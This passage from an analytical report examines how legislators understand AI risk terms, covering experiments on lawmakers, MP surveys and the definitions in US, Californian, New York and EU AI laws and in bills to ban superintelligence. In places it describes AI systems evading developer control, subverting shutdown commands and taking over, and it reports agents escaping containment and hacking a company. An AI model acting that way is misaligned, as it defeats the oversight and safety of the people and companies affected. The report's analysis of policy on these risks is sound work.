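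Both reactions are consistent with understanding the term. Leaders who are scared have presumably grasped that the subject is grave, and those who find it too far out seem to doubt the risk. The evidence is also one person's second-hand account of how others react. The suggested replacement may be less frightening partly because it leaves more out. A bank could use the same phrase for a market crash, and an official might approve money for "tail end risk mitigation" without learning that the risks included human extinction.

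Another interviewee, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, worried about how people who raise these risks come across. This person hoped that in three to five years people could tell a four-star general that they worked on such risks without seeming like "a doomsday prepper", someone who stockpiles supplies for society's collapse. That period has now passed. The 2023 statement on extinction and the debates in the House of Lords have probably made the subject more respectable, but they are not evidence of what generals think.

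A third interviewee, a health security expert at the UN, said that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury asks what that means and what the return on the investment would be. To a budget official, "there's no standard definition of preparedness". Of the three examples, this is the closest to the problem with "existential", because two professions use the same word without sharing a meaning. But the treasury official notices that the meaning is unclear and asks about it, which a lawmaker who misreads "existential" probably wouldn't do.

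Another story from the interviews shows that a policy can change even if the legislator hasn't understood the issue. An interviewee who works to influence legislators had persuaded a senior congressional staffer to take some aspects of global catastrophic risk more seriously. The interviewee then helped the staffer change a small piece of language in a directive so that a significant amount of money would go to relevant ethics research. The interviewee said the member of Congress "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues". A successful request is therefore poor evidence of what the lawmaker understood.

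Nathan and Hyams conclude that terms such as "risk mitigation" and "foresight" are more likely to persuade policymakers than the language of global catastrophic risk. They think the more dramatic language could still help raise public awareness. Both ideas are plausible, but the first is based on a few remarks. To test it, researchers would need to give similar officials different terms and compare their reactions.

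### Getting legislators' attention

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff report an experiment of roughly this kind on AI, although they varied the type of message rather than the risk term. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, covering essentially every state legislator.

Each office received one of six emails at random. There were three types of email, each with one version about technological competition and one about ethics. Some emails told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails only gave background on the think tank.

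Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone clicked on the links, or signed up for or attended a webinar for legislators. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would bring the figure to 13.4%. The researchers treat stories and expert information as equally effective, and the version about ethics did as well as the one about competition.

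The experiment measured clicks, not understanding. Someone might click on a fact sheet because the email was clear, or because it was confusing and they wanted an explanation. In a later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff write that stories "appear to help legislators get up to speed quickly". The clicks show that stories helped to get legislators' attention, but they don't show whether legislators understood the issue any better.

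Other researchers have used the same method with emails about substance use. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials. In each trial, the team sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to legislators. Some emails included a personal story, told either by the sender or on someone else's behalf. As the title suggests, these trials were also about attention.

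An email experiment could come somewhat closer to measuring what offices understand by "existential risk". Half the offices could receive a message about "existential risk" from AI and the other half the same message about "extinction risk". Both would contain two links, one to a page on whether AI could kill everyone and one to a page on fraud and deepfakes. Many people who understand the warning would still choose the deepfakes page, but random assignment should make them about equally common in both groups. If the "existential" group chose that page much more often, this would only weakly suggest that some had read the word in its milder sense, because "extinction" might simply make people more curious about the first page.

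### Agreement on vague terms

Schiff and Schiff also used their contact with state legislators to survey them. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports the online survey from late 2021 and early 2022, to which 129 legislative offices replied. The survey defined AI at the start but did not test whether respondents understood risk terms.

Democrats and Republicans agreed on a lot when the questions were general. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that they would not be too difficult to address. Nearly all (96%) supported careful management of AI, which is not surprising, since few people would say they opposed it.

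Jacobson and colleagues then followed four pieces of state legislation and found that agreement often weakened once the risks became specific. A 2019 Idaho bill covered software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Its supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The supporters then emphasized transparency more, and legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free from bias. The amended bill passed unanimously.

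The researchers suggest that defining a problem loosely can help get a first law passed, though it may make the law harder to implement. The word "existential" could help a campaign in the same way. Two legislators may both support action on existential risk from AI while one is thinking of extinction and the other of job losses. Their disagreement would become apparent when someone drafts the bill. An AI policymaker in Nathan and Hyams's study similarly complained that it is "quite difficult to have a conversation that's very meaningful" in very general terms.

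The survey is also old. Jacobson and colleagues published it in January 2026, but the legislators answered before the release of ChatGPT. The 2021 email experiment also predates ChatGPT. Legislators have since heard far more about AI, including warnings about extinction, so a story or fact sheet might now have a different effect.

### Changing what legislators support

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment that more closely resembles ControlAI's meetings. Zelizer had a staff member brief state legislators in person on bills about military veterans, and randomly chose which bills each legislator would hear about. The paper doesn't name the state.

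The experiment covered 76 legislators, about three-quarters of the chamber, and 16 bills. The staffer, who worked for the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in the subject, briefed each legislator on four of the bills. This gave 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without. Each briefing on a bill used a short research report that covered the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost. The staffer told the legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and did not discuss which politicians or interest groups supported them.

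All 76 legislators agreed to a meeting, and the staffer briefed 74 of them in person. Zelizer then checked whether they cosponsored the bills, which means publicly adding their names as supporters. Legislators cosponsored 8.1% of the bills they had not heard about and 13.5% of those they had. The difference is 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 10 points. The briefings very probably had an effect, but it could have been small.

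This is much better evidence that briefings work than ControlAI's count of signatures, because it compares each legislator's response to the four veterans' bills in the briefing with their response to the other twelve. A legislator who is generally keen on veterans' bills would be keen on both groups. ControlAI cannot tell how many of its supporters would have signed without a meeting.

Zelizer did not test what legislators had learned, and notes that information is difficult to measure directly. The briefings might instead have worked by reminding legislators that a bill existed. Zelizer argues that legislators would have known about any bill that reached a vote, so reminders should have mattered only for the others. The effect was about the same for both groups of bills, at 5.8 and 5.2 points. This is some evidence against the reminder explanation, but only six of the bills reached a vote,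 so the comparison is not very precise.

The best evidence that legislators absorbed the briefing's content comes from a bill with a serious drafting error, which the briefing pointed out. Among legislators who had not received that briefing, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Among those who had, support was about 16 points lower on both measures. If the briefing had worked only as a reminder, it should have raised support for this bill too.

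But only about 20 of the 76 legislators had heard about the flaw, so the gap amounts to three or four people. Zelizer chose this bill after the fact and acknowledges that this weakens the result. The sponsor had also corrected the flaw by the time of the vote, and the legislators who held back may have remembered the warning without noticing that it no longer applied.

The briefings mainly influenced legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. Zelizer also doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on something as prominent as Obamacare. Veterans' bills drew unusually little lobbying in this legislature, where none of the 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. Legislators who hear about AI from technology companies as well as safety campaigners may be harder to persuade.

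Who gives the briefing also seems to matter. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four later experiments in two state legislatures between March 2016 and March 2018. A nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. An advocate who explains extinction risk clearly might therefore still have less effect than a parliamentary researcher with the same facts. This also makes it hard to judge a term by how many legislators it wins over, since a good term from a distrusted speaker could do worse than a poor one from a trusted speaker.

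### Changing how offices use research

Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, tested longer contact between researchers and congressional offices on policy for children and families. They randomly assigned 96 offices either to a programme that put them in touch with researchers or to a control group that received links to publicly available research. They also randomly assigned 226 researchers either to the programme or to ordinary training in how to engage with policymakers.

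The programme began with a meeting to find out what an office wanted to know. Its staff then matched the office with a small team of researchers with relevant expertise, trained those researchers to work with Congress, and arranged further meetings. Some offices asked for fact sheets, and others could ask for testimony or help wording a bill. Most AI briefings instead start with a message the briefer has already chosen.

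To measure the results, Crowley and colleagues surveyed congressional staff about the value of research and read the bills their offices introduced. Offices in the programme rated research 7% higher as a way of understanding issues, but not as a direct guide to decisions or a way of justifying positions. About 23% more of them introduced bills on children and families that contained language about research evidence.

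A staffer can value research more without understanding it. The language in the bills is more concrete, but the coders counted calls for new studies as well as references to existing findings, so a member could introduce a bill asking scientists to study a problem without knowing much about it. Staff, mainly legislative assistants, filled in the survey, so it doesn't show what the members thought.

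Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, ran a trial on state legislators' use of research in their public statements. Long, Green and colleagues, in *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*, surveyed 80 congressional staff on how much they used and valued research. A researcher studying AI terms could look for mistakes in legislators' public statements, though correct usage would prove little about whether they understood the terms.

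Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, comes closer to studying what legislators know, because a belief about public opinion can be right or wrong, unlike a click or a cosponsorship. In a field experiment on public opinion, Kalla found that most state legislators did not care to learn what the public thought and misperceived their constituents' views as a result. This suggests that many lawmakers may also not bother to read definitions people send them.

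### Asking MPs a question with a right answer

British MPs have twice answered a statistics question for pollsters. In November and December 2011, Ipsos asked 97 MPs, "If you spin a coin twice, what is the probability of getting two heads?" Each spin has a 50% chance of heads, so the answer is 50% of 50%, or 25%.

Only 40% of the MPs answered correctly, and 45% said 50%. In an online survey a year earlier, 30% of the public gave the right answer. Ipsos' *Use of data and statistics* reports that 77% of MPs had said they were confident dealing with numbers. That confidence is not quite comparable with the test result, since someone who handles budgets well may still get a question about coins wrong. But the results suggest that asking lawmakers whether they understand a warning would be a poor substitute for testing them, as it was with "adaptation" in the climate interviews.

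The Royal Statistical Society had the question asked again a decade later, and 101 MPs answered online between November 2021 and January 2022. This time 52% got it right. In *Behind the numbers*, Masters, one of the society's statistical ambassadors, calculates that the change since 2011 could be anything from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 24, but considers an improvement likely.

Even if the improvement is real, the MPs may not have become better at probability. The new question said "toss a fair coin" instead of "spin a coin", which removes doubt about whether the coin is biased. MPs also answered on a screen rather than to an interviewer, so they had more chance to work out the answer or look it up. Parliament's membership had changed too. The Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs* gives a score of 68% for MPs first elected between 2001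 and 2009, and 38% for those who arrived in 2019.

MPs in the second survey also answered a harder question about a virus test. They were told that the test's false-positive rate was one in 1,000 and asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the virus. The question can't be answered without knowing how common the virus is and how often the test misses it. Only 16% of MPs chose "Not enough information to know".

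The question defined the false-positive rate in brackets as the proportion of people without the virus who get a positive result, but most MPs still drew the wrong conclusion or said they didn't know. Some may also have assumed that a survey question must have a numerical answer. Lawmakers given a printed definition of "existential risk" might likewise understand the term but miss its implications, such as why a 1% chance of extinction could deserve more attention than a much more likely disaster.

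Neither survey tested risk vocabulary, not even verbal probabilities such as "unlikely". But the surveys show that around 100 MPs will answer questions they might get wrong, at least when a pollster asks and doesn't publish their names.

### How many legislators a wording test would need

The main obstacle to testing wording on legislators is that there are not many of them. Suppose that 40% of MPs correctly explain "existential risk" and 55% correctly explain a plainer phrase. A researcher would want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and would use the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

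(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The next term measures how much individual answers vary. The last is the square of the difference, so halving the difference makes the required sample about four times as large.

Two groups of 170 make 340 people, more than half of the 650 members of the House of Commons. In 2011 Ipsos contacted 325 MPs and interviewed 125. At that rate, contacting every MP would produce 250 interviews. Ipsos asked only 97 of the 125 the statistics questions, to keep the interviews short.

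There are far more state legislators in the United States, but they are harder to survey. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 and got 129 replies, a response rate of just under 2%. To get 340 replies at that rate, they would have had to email more than 19,000. Schiff and Schiff could run their experiment on the same population because they counted an office ignoring the email as a result, whereas a comprehension test gets no data from people who don't reply.

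Local officials are easier to reach. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a survey by Horowitz and Kahn of 690 local officials' attitudes to uses of AI such as autonomous vehicles and surgery. The table shows the smallest difference a researcher could detect between two halves of each of these samples if 40% of the first half explained the term correctly.

| Group surveyed | People who answered | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
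|---|---|---|
| Congressional staff | 80 | about 30 percentage points |
| MPs, 2021–22 | 101 | about 27 percentage points |
| US state legislators, 2021–22 | 129 | about 24 percentage points |
| US local officials | 690 | about 11 percentage points |

In the German climate experiment, plainer wording raised the average score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the effect on legislators were about that size, only the survey of local officials would have a good chance of detecting it. Local officials may know less about AI policy than national legislators do, so the survey's results might not apply to national legislators.

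Zelizer got around a similar shortage by using 16 bills, which turned 76 legislators into 1,216 observations. A researcher could likewise ask each MP to explain several AI terms, randomly showing the MP either the technical or the plain version of each. This would help show whether plain wording works better on average. It would provide much less evidence about any single term, because each MP can explain "existential risk" only once. Seeing "extinction risk" first would also give an MP a strong hint about what "existential risk" means.

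Wording tests could also be run on staff, who outnumber legislators. A staffer's understanding can matter more than the member's, as the story about the congressional directive shows. But the survey of congressional staff reached only 80 people, so a wording test would need a much bigger recruitment effort.

Measuring how common the misreading is would be far easier, because that requires only one group. If 100 MPs explained "existential risk" in their own words, the share who gave the milder meaning would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, apart from any bias in who replied. Ipsos already runs regular surveys of MPs in which several clients share the cost, so a researcher could start by paying for one open-ended question.

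## What happens to risk words in laws and official statements

Researchers have asked few legislators to explain "existential risk", but some legislators have voted for a law that defines it. Laws usually define their key terms because courts and officials have to apply those terms to people who may dispute their meaning. These definitions are good evidence of what a law covers, but weaker evidence of what legislators understood, since a small group of drafters chooses the words and many members probably vote without studying them.

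### The American law that defines "existential risk"

In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of that year's defence bill. It required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. The Act, as codified in the US Code, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human ..." and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

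A lawmaker who takes "existential" to mean "very serious" would therefore misread this Act. The Act also differs from Bostrom, who counts a permanent collapse or dystopia as existential even if people survive. The Act classes those outcomes as global catastrophic risks, together with disasters from which the world would recover in a few decades. RAND (2024), the research organisation that carried out the assessment, quotes a definition from the UN's disaster risk office that is closer to Bostrom's, covering both extinction and "the irreversible end of development".

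The Act began as a Senate bill in June 2022, and some of its wording changed before it became law. The table paraphrases the definitions in the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) and in the final law.

| Term | Senate bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Risk of human extinction | Potential for an outcome that causes human extinction |
| Global catastrophic risk | Events that could harm, set back or destroy civilisation worldwide | Events that could harm or set back civilisation worldwide |
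| Global catastrophic and existential threats | Threats that could badly harm or destroy civilisation worldwide, or cause extinction | Threats that could make critical infrastructure fail, or badly harm civilisation |

Congress may have dropped "destroy" and "extinction" from the last two definitions because it changed who was responsible for the assessment. The Senate bill gave the job to the President, supported by a committee from across the government. The final law gave it to Homeland Security and FEMA, which normally deal with infrastructure and disasters. This is a guess, since neither text explains the changes. Alarm at the words seems a less likely reason, because the law still uses "extinction" to define existential risk.

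Read literally, the last definition counts something as a "global catastrophic and existential threat" if it could make critical infrastructure fail, even if it isn't global and doesn't threaten anyone's existence. The Act takes its meaning of "critical infrastructure" from an older law about systems vital to the United States, so a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a month might qualify. The Act's examples are mostly on a larger scale, such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts. They also include threats from "emerging technologies", which RAND took to cover AI and advances in synthetic biology.

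RAND's analysts then interpreted the definitions broadly. They noted that even "extinction" has more than one meaning, since some researchers count a fall below 5,000 people as extinction. People also disagree about whether humanity would continue if everyone uploaded their minds to computers. Partly for these reasons, RAND looked beyond deaths to well-being and the stability of institutions. It also included slow harms, such as a collapse that follows years of building AI into critical infrastructure, although the Act refers to "events or incidents". The analysts knew the specialist meaning, because they explain Bostrom's and Ord's definitions in the same chapter.

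A definition in one law doesn't bind politicians when they speak. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, points out that the US president and several federal agencies have called climate change an existential threat, while the assessment does not identify it as an existential risk. Pielke thinks the government should bring its views into line with the science. That may be partly right, but some of the disagreement could be about words. A president who calls climate change "existential" may mean it threatens the existence of low-lying islands or coastal towns, and humanity could survive their loss.

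### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It doesn't define existential risk. Its main term is "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, sets out in detail. The company's model must pose a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing materially to at least one of these outcomes in a single incident:

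- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it

The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

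The exceptions include one for lawful activity by the federal government. The law also covers only "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less computing power falls outside the definition even if it causes many deaths.

The definition matters because companies' duties depend on it. Large developers must publish their methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and no frontier developer may make a materially false statement about that risk. If "catastrophic" had only its everyday meaning, a company could argue that almost any harm was not catastrophic.

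An earlier version of the bill, as summarised by the California State Assembly, set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The threshold fell to 50 while the bill was in the legislature. This brought smaller disasters within the law, but it doesn't show that legislators had changed their minds about extinction.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way after the governor signed it. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original December 2025 law used the term "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed it on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended version of March 2026 replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". The New York State Senate's *An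 act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same thresholds, the same three kinds of model behaviour and the same exceptions as California's law, and takes effect in January 2027.

New York's change from "critical" to the graver-sounding "catastrophic" came from a political bargain and a wish to match California, so it is weak evidence of how the state's legislators understood the risk. The amended law is wider, because its definition requires half as many casualties, but it is also weaker in several ways. The original version banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required an independent audit every year. The amended version drops both provisions and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

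Both state laws use the term "loss of control", but neither defines it. If a company loses control of a frontier model and this causes even one death or bodily injury, the company must report it as a "critical safety incident". The opening findings of California's law also list loss of control as an example of a catastrophic risk. New York's findings are very similar but leave out the examples. New York did keep the reporting duty, which has more practical effect than the examples.

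### "Systemic risk" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the most advanced general-purpose models, without setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a risk that is specific to these models' capabilities and can spread widely through the chain of companies that build on or use them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are so widely used or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

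In finance, "systemic risk" already means the danger that one failure will spread through the financial system. An official with a finance background would understand the part about spreading, but might not guess that the term could also cover an AI system escaping human control.

Recital 110 of the AI Act, an introductory passage that helps explain the law, gives examples of systemic risks ranging from discriminatory content to weapons development and models that copy themselves. It also mentions a chain reaction that could harm a whole community, a whole field of activity or "an entire city". Harm to a city falls far short of human extinction, but the recital presents its list as incomplete, so it doesn't exclude extinction.

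A separate code of practice gives companies the details. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies following the code must always assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code therefore uses the term "loss of control", even though the Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't.

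The AI Act sets a low threshold for the term "serious incident", which includes an incident that leads to a single death. An official could therefore deal with a "serious incident" involving one death and a "systemic risk" that might involve millions, and the adjectives alone would not show which was worse.

### Three events under the same laws

Suppose a frontier model covered by these laws causes three events. In the first, it attacks a hospital's computers without human oversight and 60 patients die. In the second, it escapes its developer's control and causes an outage that costs $2 billion but hurts nobody. In the third, it escapes and kills everyone. The table shows which legal terms would cover the risk of each event.

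| Law and term | 60 deaths | $2 billion outage | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law: existential risk | No | No | Yes |
| US federal law: global catastrophic risk | No | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| US federal law: global catastrophic and existential threats | Probably not | Possibly, if critical infrastructure fails | Yes |
| California and New York: catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, if the loss counts as property | Yes, if it is a single incident |
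| EU: systemic risk | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |

The 60 deaths exceed the threshold of 50 in California and New York. New York's original wording would also have required at least 40 serious injuries. The EU sets no number, so a regulator would have to consider how the harm arose and whether it could spread.

The outage is harder to classify, even though $2 billion is well above the threshold. If it destroyed equipment or data worth that much, the state laws would probably cover it. But if shops only lost sales, a court might have to decide whether that was a loss of "property".

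All five terms cover extinction, but only "existential risk" sets it apart from lesser disasters. Even the state laws might not cover every route to extinction. If AI systems gradually pushed people out of power over decades and humanity then died out, it would be hard to identify a "single incident". A permanent takeover in which nobody was hurt would have to qualify through the property people lost, even though the main harm would be the end of human self-government.

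The state thresholds are useful because a regulator can apply them. An official can count casualties and estimate the value of damaged property, but it would be very hard to prove in court that a company had threatened "humanity's longterm potential", in Ord's phrase. A low threshold also lets regulators act on early accidents, whereas a law that required companies to report only extinction would apply too late to be of any use.

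The state laws use "catastrophic risk" for harms of very different sizes. The term covers events with as few as about 50 casualties as well as extinction, which would kill about 8 billion people. A company that tells a regulator its model poses a "catastrophic risk" could mean either. California and New York allow companies to set several levels of risk in their safety frameworks, so a company could give extinction its own level, but neither state requires this.

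Scale also affects how small a probability is worth worrying about. A 0.1% chance of an accident that kills 60 people might seem acceptable to a regulator. A 0.1% chance of extinction is equivalent, on average, to:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8 million deaths

Both state laws make the size of the harm much clearer than the word "catastrophic" does in ordinary speech. They leave its likelihood about as vague, because they require the risk to be "material" but don't give a probability.

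Other official documents use "catastrophic" for much larger disasters. RAND quotes a paper submitted to the UN's disaster risk office that sets the threshold for global catastrophic risk at over 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The American assessment, in its discussion of climate change, cites a report that defines a catastrophic health risk as the death of a quarter of the population, or about 2 billion people worldwide. Someone who reads these documents with California's definition in mind could therefore greatly underestimate the harm they describe. The word "global" should make this mistake less likely, but no one has measured how often it happens.

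### Two bills to ban superintelligence

A law that bans superintelligence has to identify a forbidden system before the system harms anyone, so it can't define superintelligence by the number of casualties. Two bills introduced in 2026 would ban it in Britain and the United States. Their supporters describe superintelligence mainly by what it would be able to do. As of early December 2026, neither bill has become law.

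The British bill is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The law firm Pinsent Masons' article *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drew it up and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time. According to ControlAI, the bill would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK and monitor and restrict its "precursors". It would also start a UK-led effort to negotiate an international agreement.

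In California Insider's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI describes superintelligence as AI that can threaten national security on its own, "escape human oversight" and destabilise relations between countries. This describes how dangerous a system is rather than how intelligent it is. A system only as intelligent as a human could fit the description if it copied itself widely enough. A bill's drafters need to decide whether to ban such systems, though a campaigner can leave the question open in an interview.

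In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. They had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so the first reactions were mostly to the bill's name and summaries of it. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* calls "superintelligence" a "nebulous term without a clear-cut definition".

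Descriptions of the American bill combine at least two ideas, superhuman ability and loss of human control. Common Dreams, a news site, reports that the bill would ban AI capable of surpassing human cognition and performance, as well as programs that could overthrow governments or subvert commands to shut down. In a statement from his office, Senator Bernie Sanders instead describes a ban on "systems that humanity cannot fully control". These groups only partly overlap, since a very intelligent system might obey every command and a much less intelligent one might escape human control.

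The bill also covers systems with "precursor" traits, warning signs that could appear before superintelligence. Regulators could test for these traits, but including them may extend the ban to existing AI. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders' office lists unauthorised cyberattacks and subverting shutdown commands among the dangerous capabilities that a new agency would make companies remove. Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had already escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. Few people would call those agents superintelligent, but they had at least one of the listed capabilities.

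These boundaries matter because a company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the authorities dissolve it. A judge would want a clearer test than whether humanity can "fully" control a system, since people don't fully control many ordinary computer programs.

A change of wording need not reflect a misunderstanding. ControlAI insists on "extinction" in its campaign statement, yet its bill targets superintelligence and its precursors. The bill is still meant to prevent extinction, but a ban has to describe what people may not build.

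### How the Bletchley Declaration describes the danger

Diplomats have to find wording that every government signing a declaration will accept. The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, about five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted that statement in a speech and warned that, in the most extreme case, humanity could lose control of AI completely.

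US Vice President Kamala Harris used "existential" more broadly in a speech in London on the summit's first day. She said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. Then, deliberately playing on the word's two senses, she argued that AI's present harms can feel existential too, and gave the example of an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

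Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reports that the UK, the US, China and the EU were among the signatories of the summit's declaration. They agreed that the most advanced AI models have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This wording avoids the argument about what counts as existential. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse.

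The declaration gives no threshold for "catastrophic". Governments could sign it whether they were worried about extinction or about a cyberattack on a few hospitals. This probably made agreement easier, just as vague wording helped American state legislators agree about AI. But it also means the signatures don't show how many governments accepted that AI might cause human extinction.

In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that the declaration does not mention an AI takeover or the death of every human. The commentator still gave the wording "maybe B+" because it was slightly better than expected, and was more impressed by the number and importance of the countries that signed.

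The absence of "extinction" is weak evidence that governments misunderstood the warning. Sunak had just quoted a sentence about extinction, so the host government knew what the experts had said. Some governments may have doubted the risk, and others may have thought the word would alarm the public or discourage another country from signing. The final text doesn't show why the word is missing, but the drafts would help if they showed who had proposed or removed it.

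The declaration also warns of loss of control, which it calls "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". "Alignment" here means getting AI systems to do what people want. The UK government's press release used simpler words, "unintended issues of control of frontier AI", but the longer phrase appears word for word in Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, which credits it to "international approaches". Legislators who don't know the technical meaning of "alignment" could easily think the phrase is about faulty products, and the phrase doesn't mention that some experts fear the fault could kill everyone.

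## Which words communicators recommend and why they disagree

People who communicate about AI risk disagree about what to say instead of "existential risk". Some recommend "extinction". Others prefer "catastrophic" or "extreme" risk, which sounds more like ordinary policy. Others would start with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs. Some critics would rather stop talking about the end of humanity.

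Communicators disagree partly because they want different things. A campaigner who wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence needs listeners to take in the whole warning, while the sponsor of a bill on safety reports may only need votes. They also rely on different evidence. The case for starting with present harms rests mostly on surveys and experiments, and the other cases on argument, experience or history.

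### Saying "extinction" when that is what you mean

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, call "existential risk" jargon and advise people to say "extinction risk" whenever that term will work, because it "will be clear to everyone". They don't test that claim, but it is plausible. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives the same advice to anyone talking specifically about extinction.

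Cotton-Barratt and Ord also give an example of what the word "extinction" leaves out. A totalitarian regime takes over the earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. The volcano causes the extinction, but humanity loses most of its future when the regime takes power, and a warning about extinction alone would miss that earlier loss.

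AI could cause a similar loss. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects that people would "permanently lose control" of superintelligence built without better safety methods, and that "most people could die" as a result (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). If some people survived but never regained control, specialists would call this an existential catastrophe, but not extinction.

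The researcher Andrew Critch would deal with this by redefining the terms. According to jbkjr's *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch keeps "existential risk" for extinction and calls the other outcomes "societal-scale risks". People can agree fairly easily on whether humans are extinct, but not on which futures would be equally bad. The drawbacks are that "existential" would gain yet another meaning, and that permanent tyranny would be called a "societal-scale risk", a term that could also describe a recession.

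MIRI recommends blunt language mainly because it wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide and doubts that anything short of the full warning would persuade them. This reason matters less to groups with smaller aims. A group that wants a law requiring companies to report accidents might get it without mentioning extinction. MIRI also values candour. It says many people at other organisations agree with it in private but give the public a watered-down message, and that audiences know when someone is manipulating them.

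Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that listeners pick up on shame, so a warning is easier to dismiss when the speaker seems embarrassed by it. Soares recommends that speakers name what they see as the main problem, as in "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." Someone who fears superintelligence but talks only about terrorists making bioweapons is not following this advice.

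Soares argues from experience. At a dinner with an elected official, the other guests' boldest remark was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that," and described superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. This official clearly didn't need a gentler message, but Soares chose which dinner to describe, and officials who dine with AI safety advocates are probably unusual.

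Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky also sought endorsements for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment. Nobody sent similar people a milder version of the book, so the praise doesn't show that bluntness helped. For the same reason, the signatures ControlAI won for a text containing "extinction" don't show that the word helped.

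The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares quotes him as sceptical that AI's current path will lead to human extinction, but in favour of "prudent steps" against the worst outcomes. His case shows that someone can understand the warning, mostly disbelieve it and still support action.

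A commenter on Soares's 2025 essay agrees that people should state their concerns plainly, but objects to presenting them as obvious. When a speaker treats a contested claim as common knowledge, listeners may feel less free to ask, "Why do you think that?"

### A plain warning in September 2026

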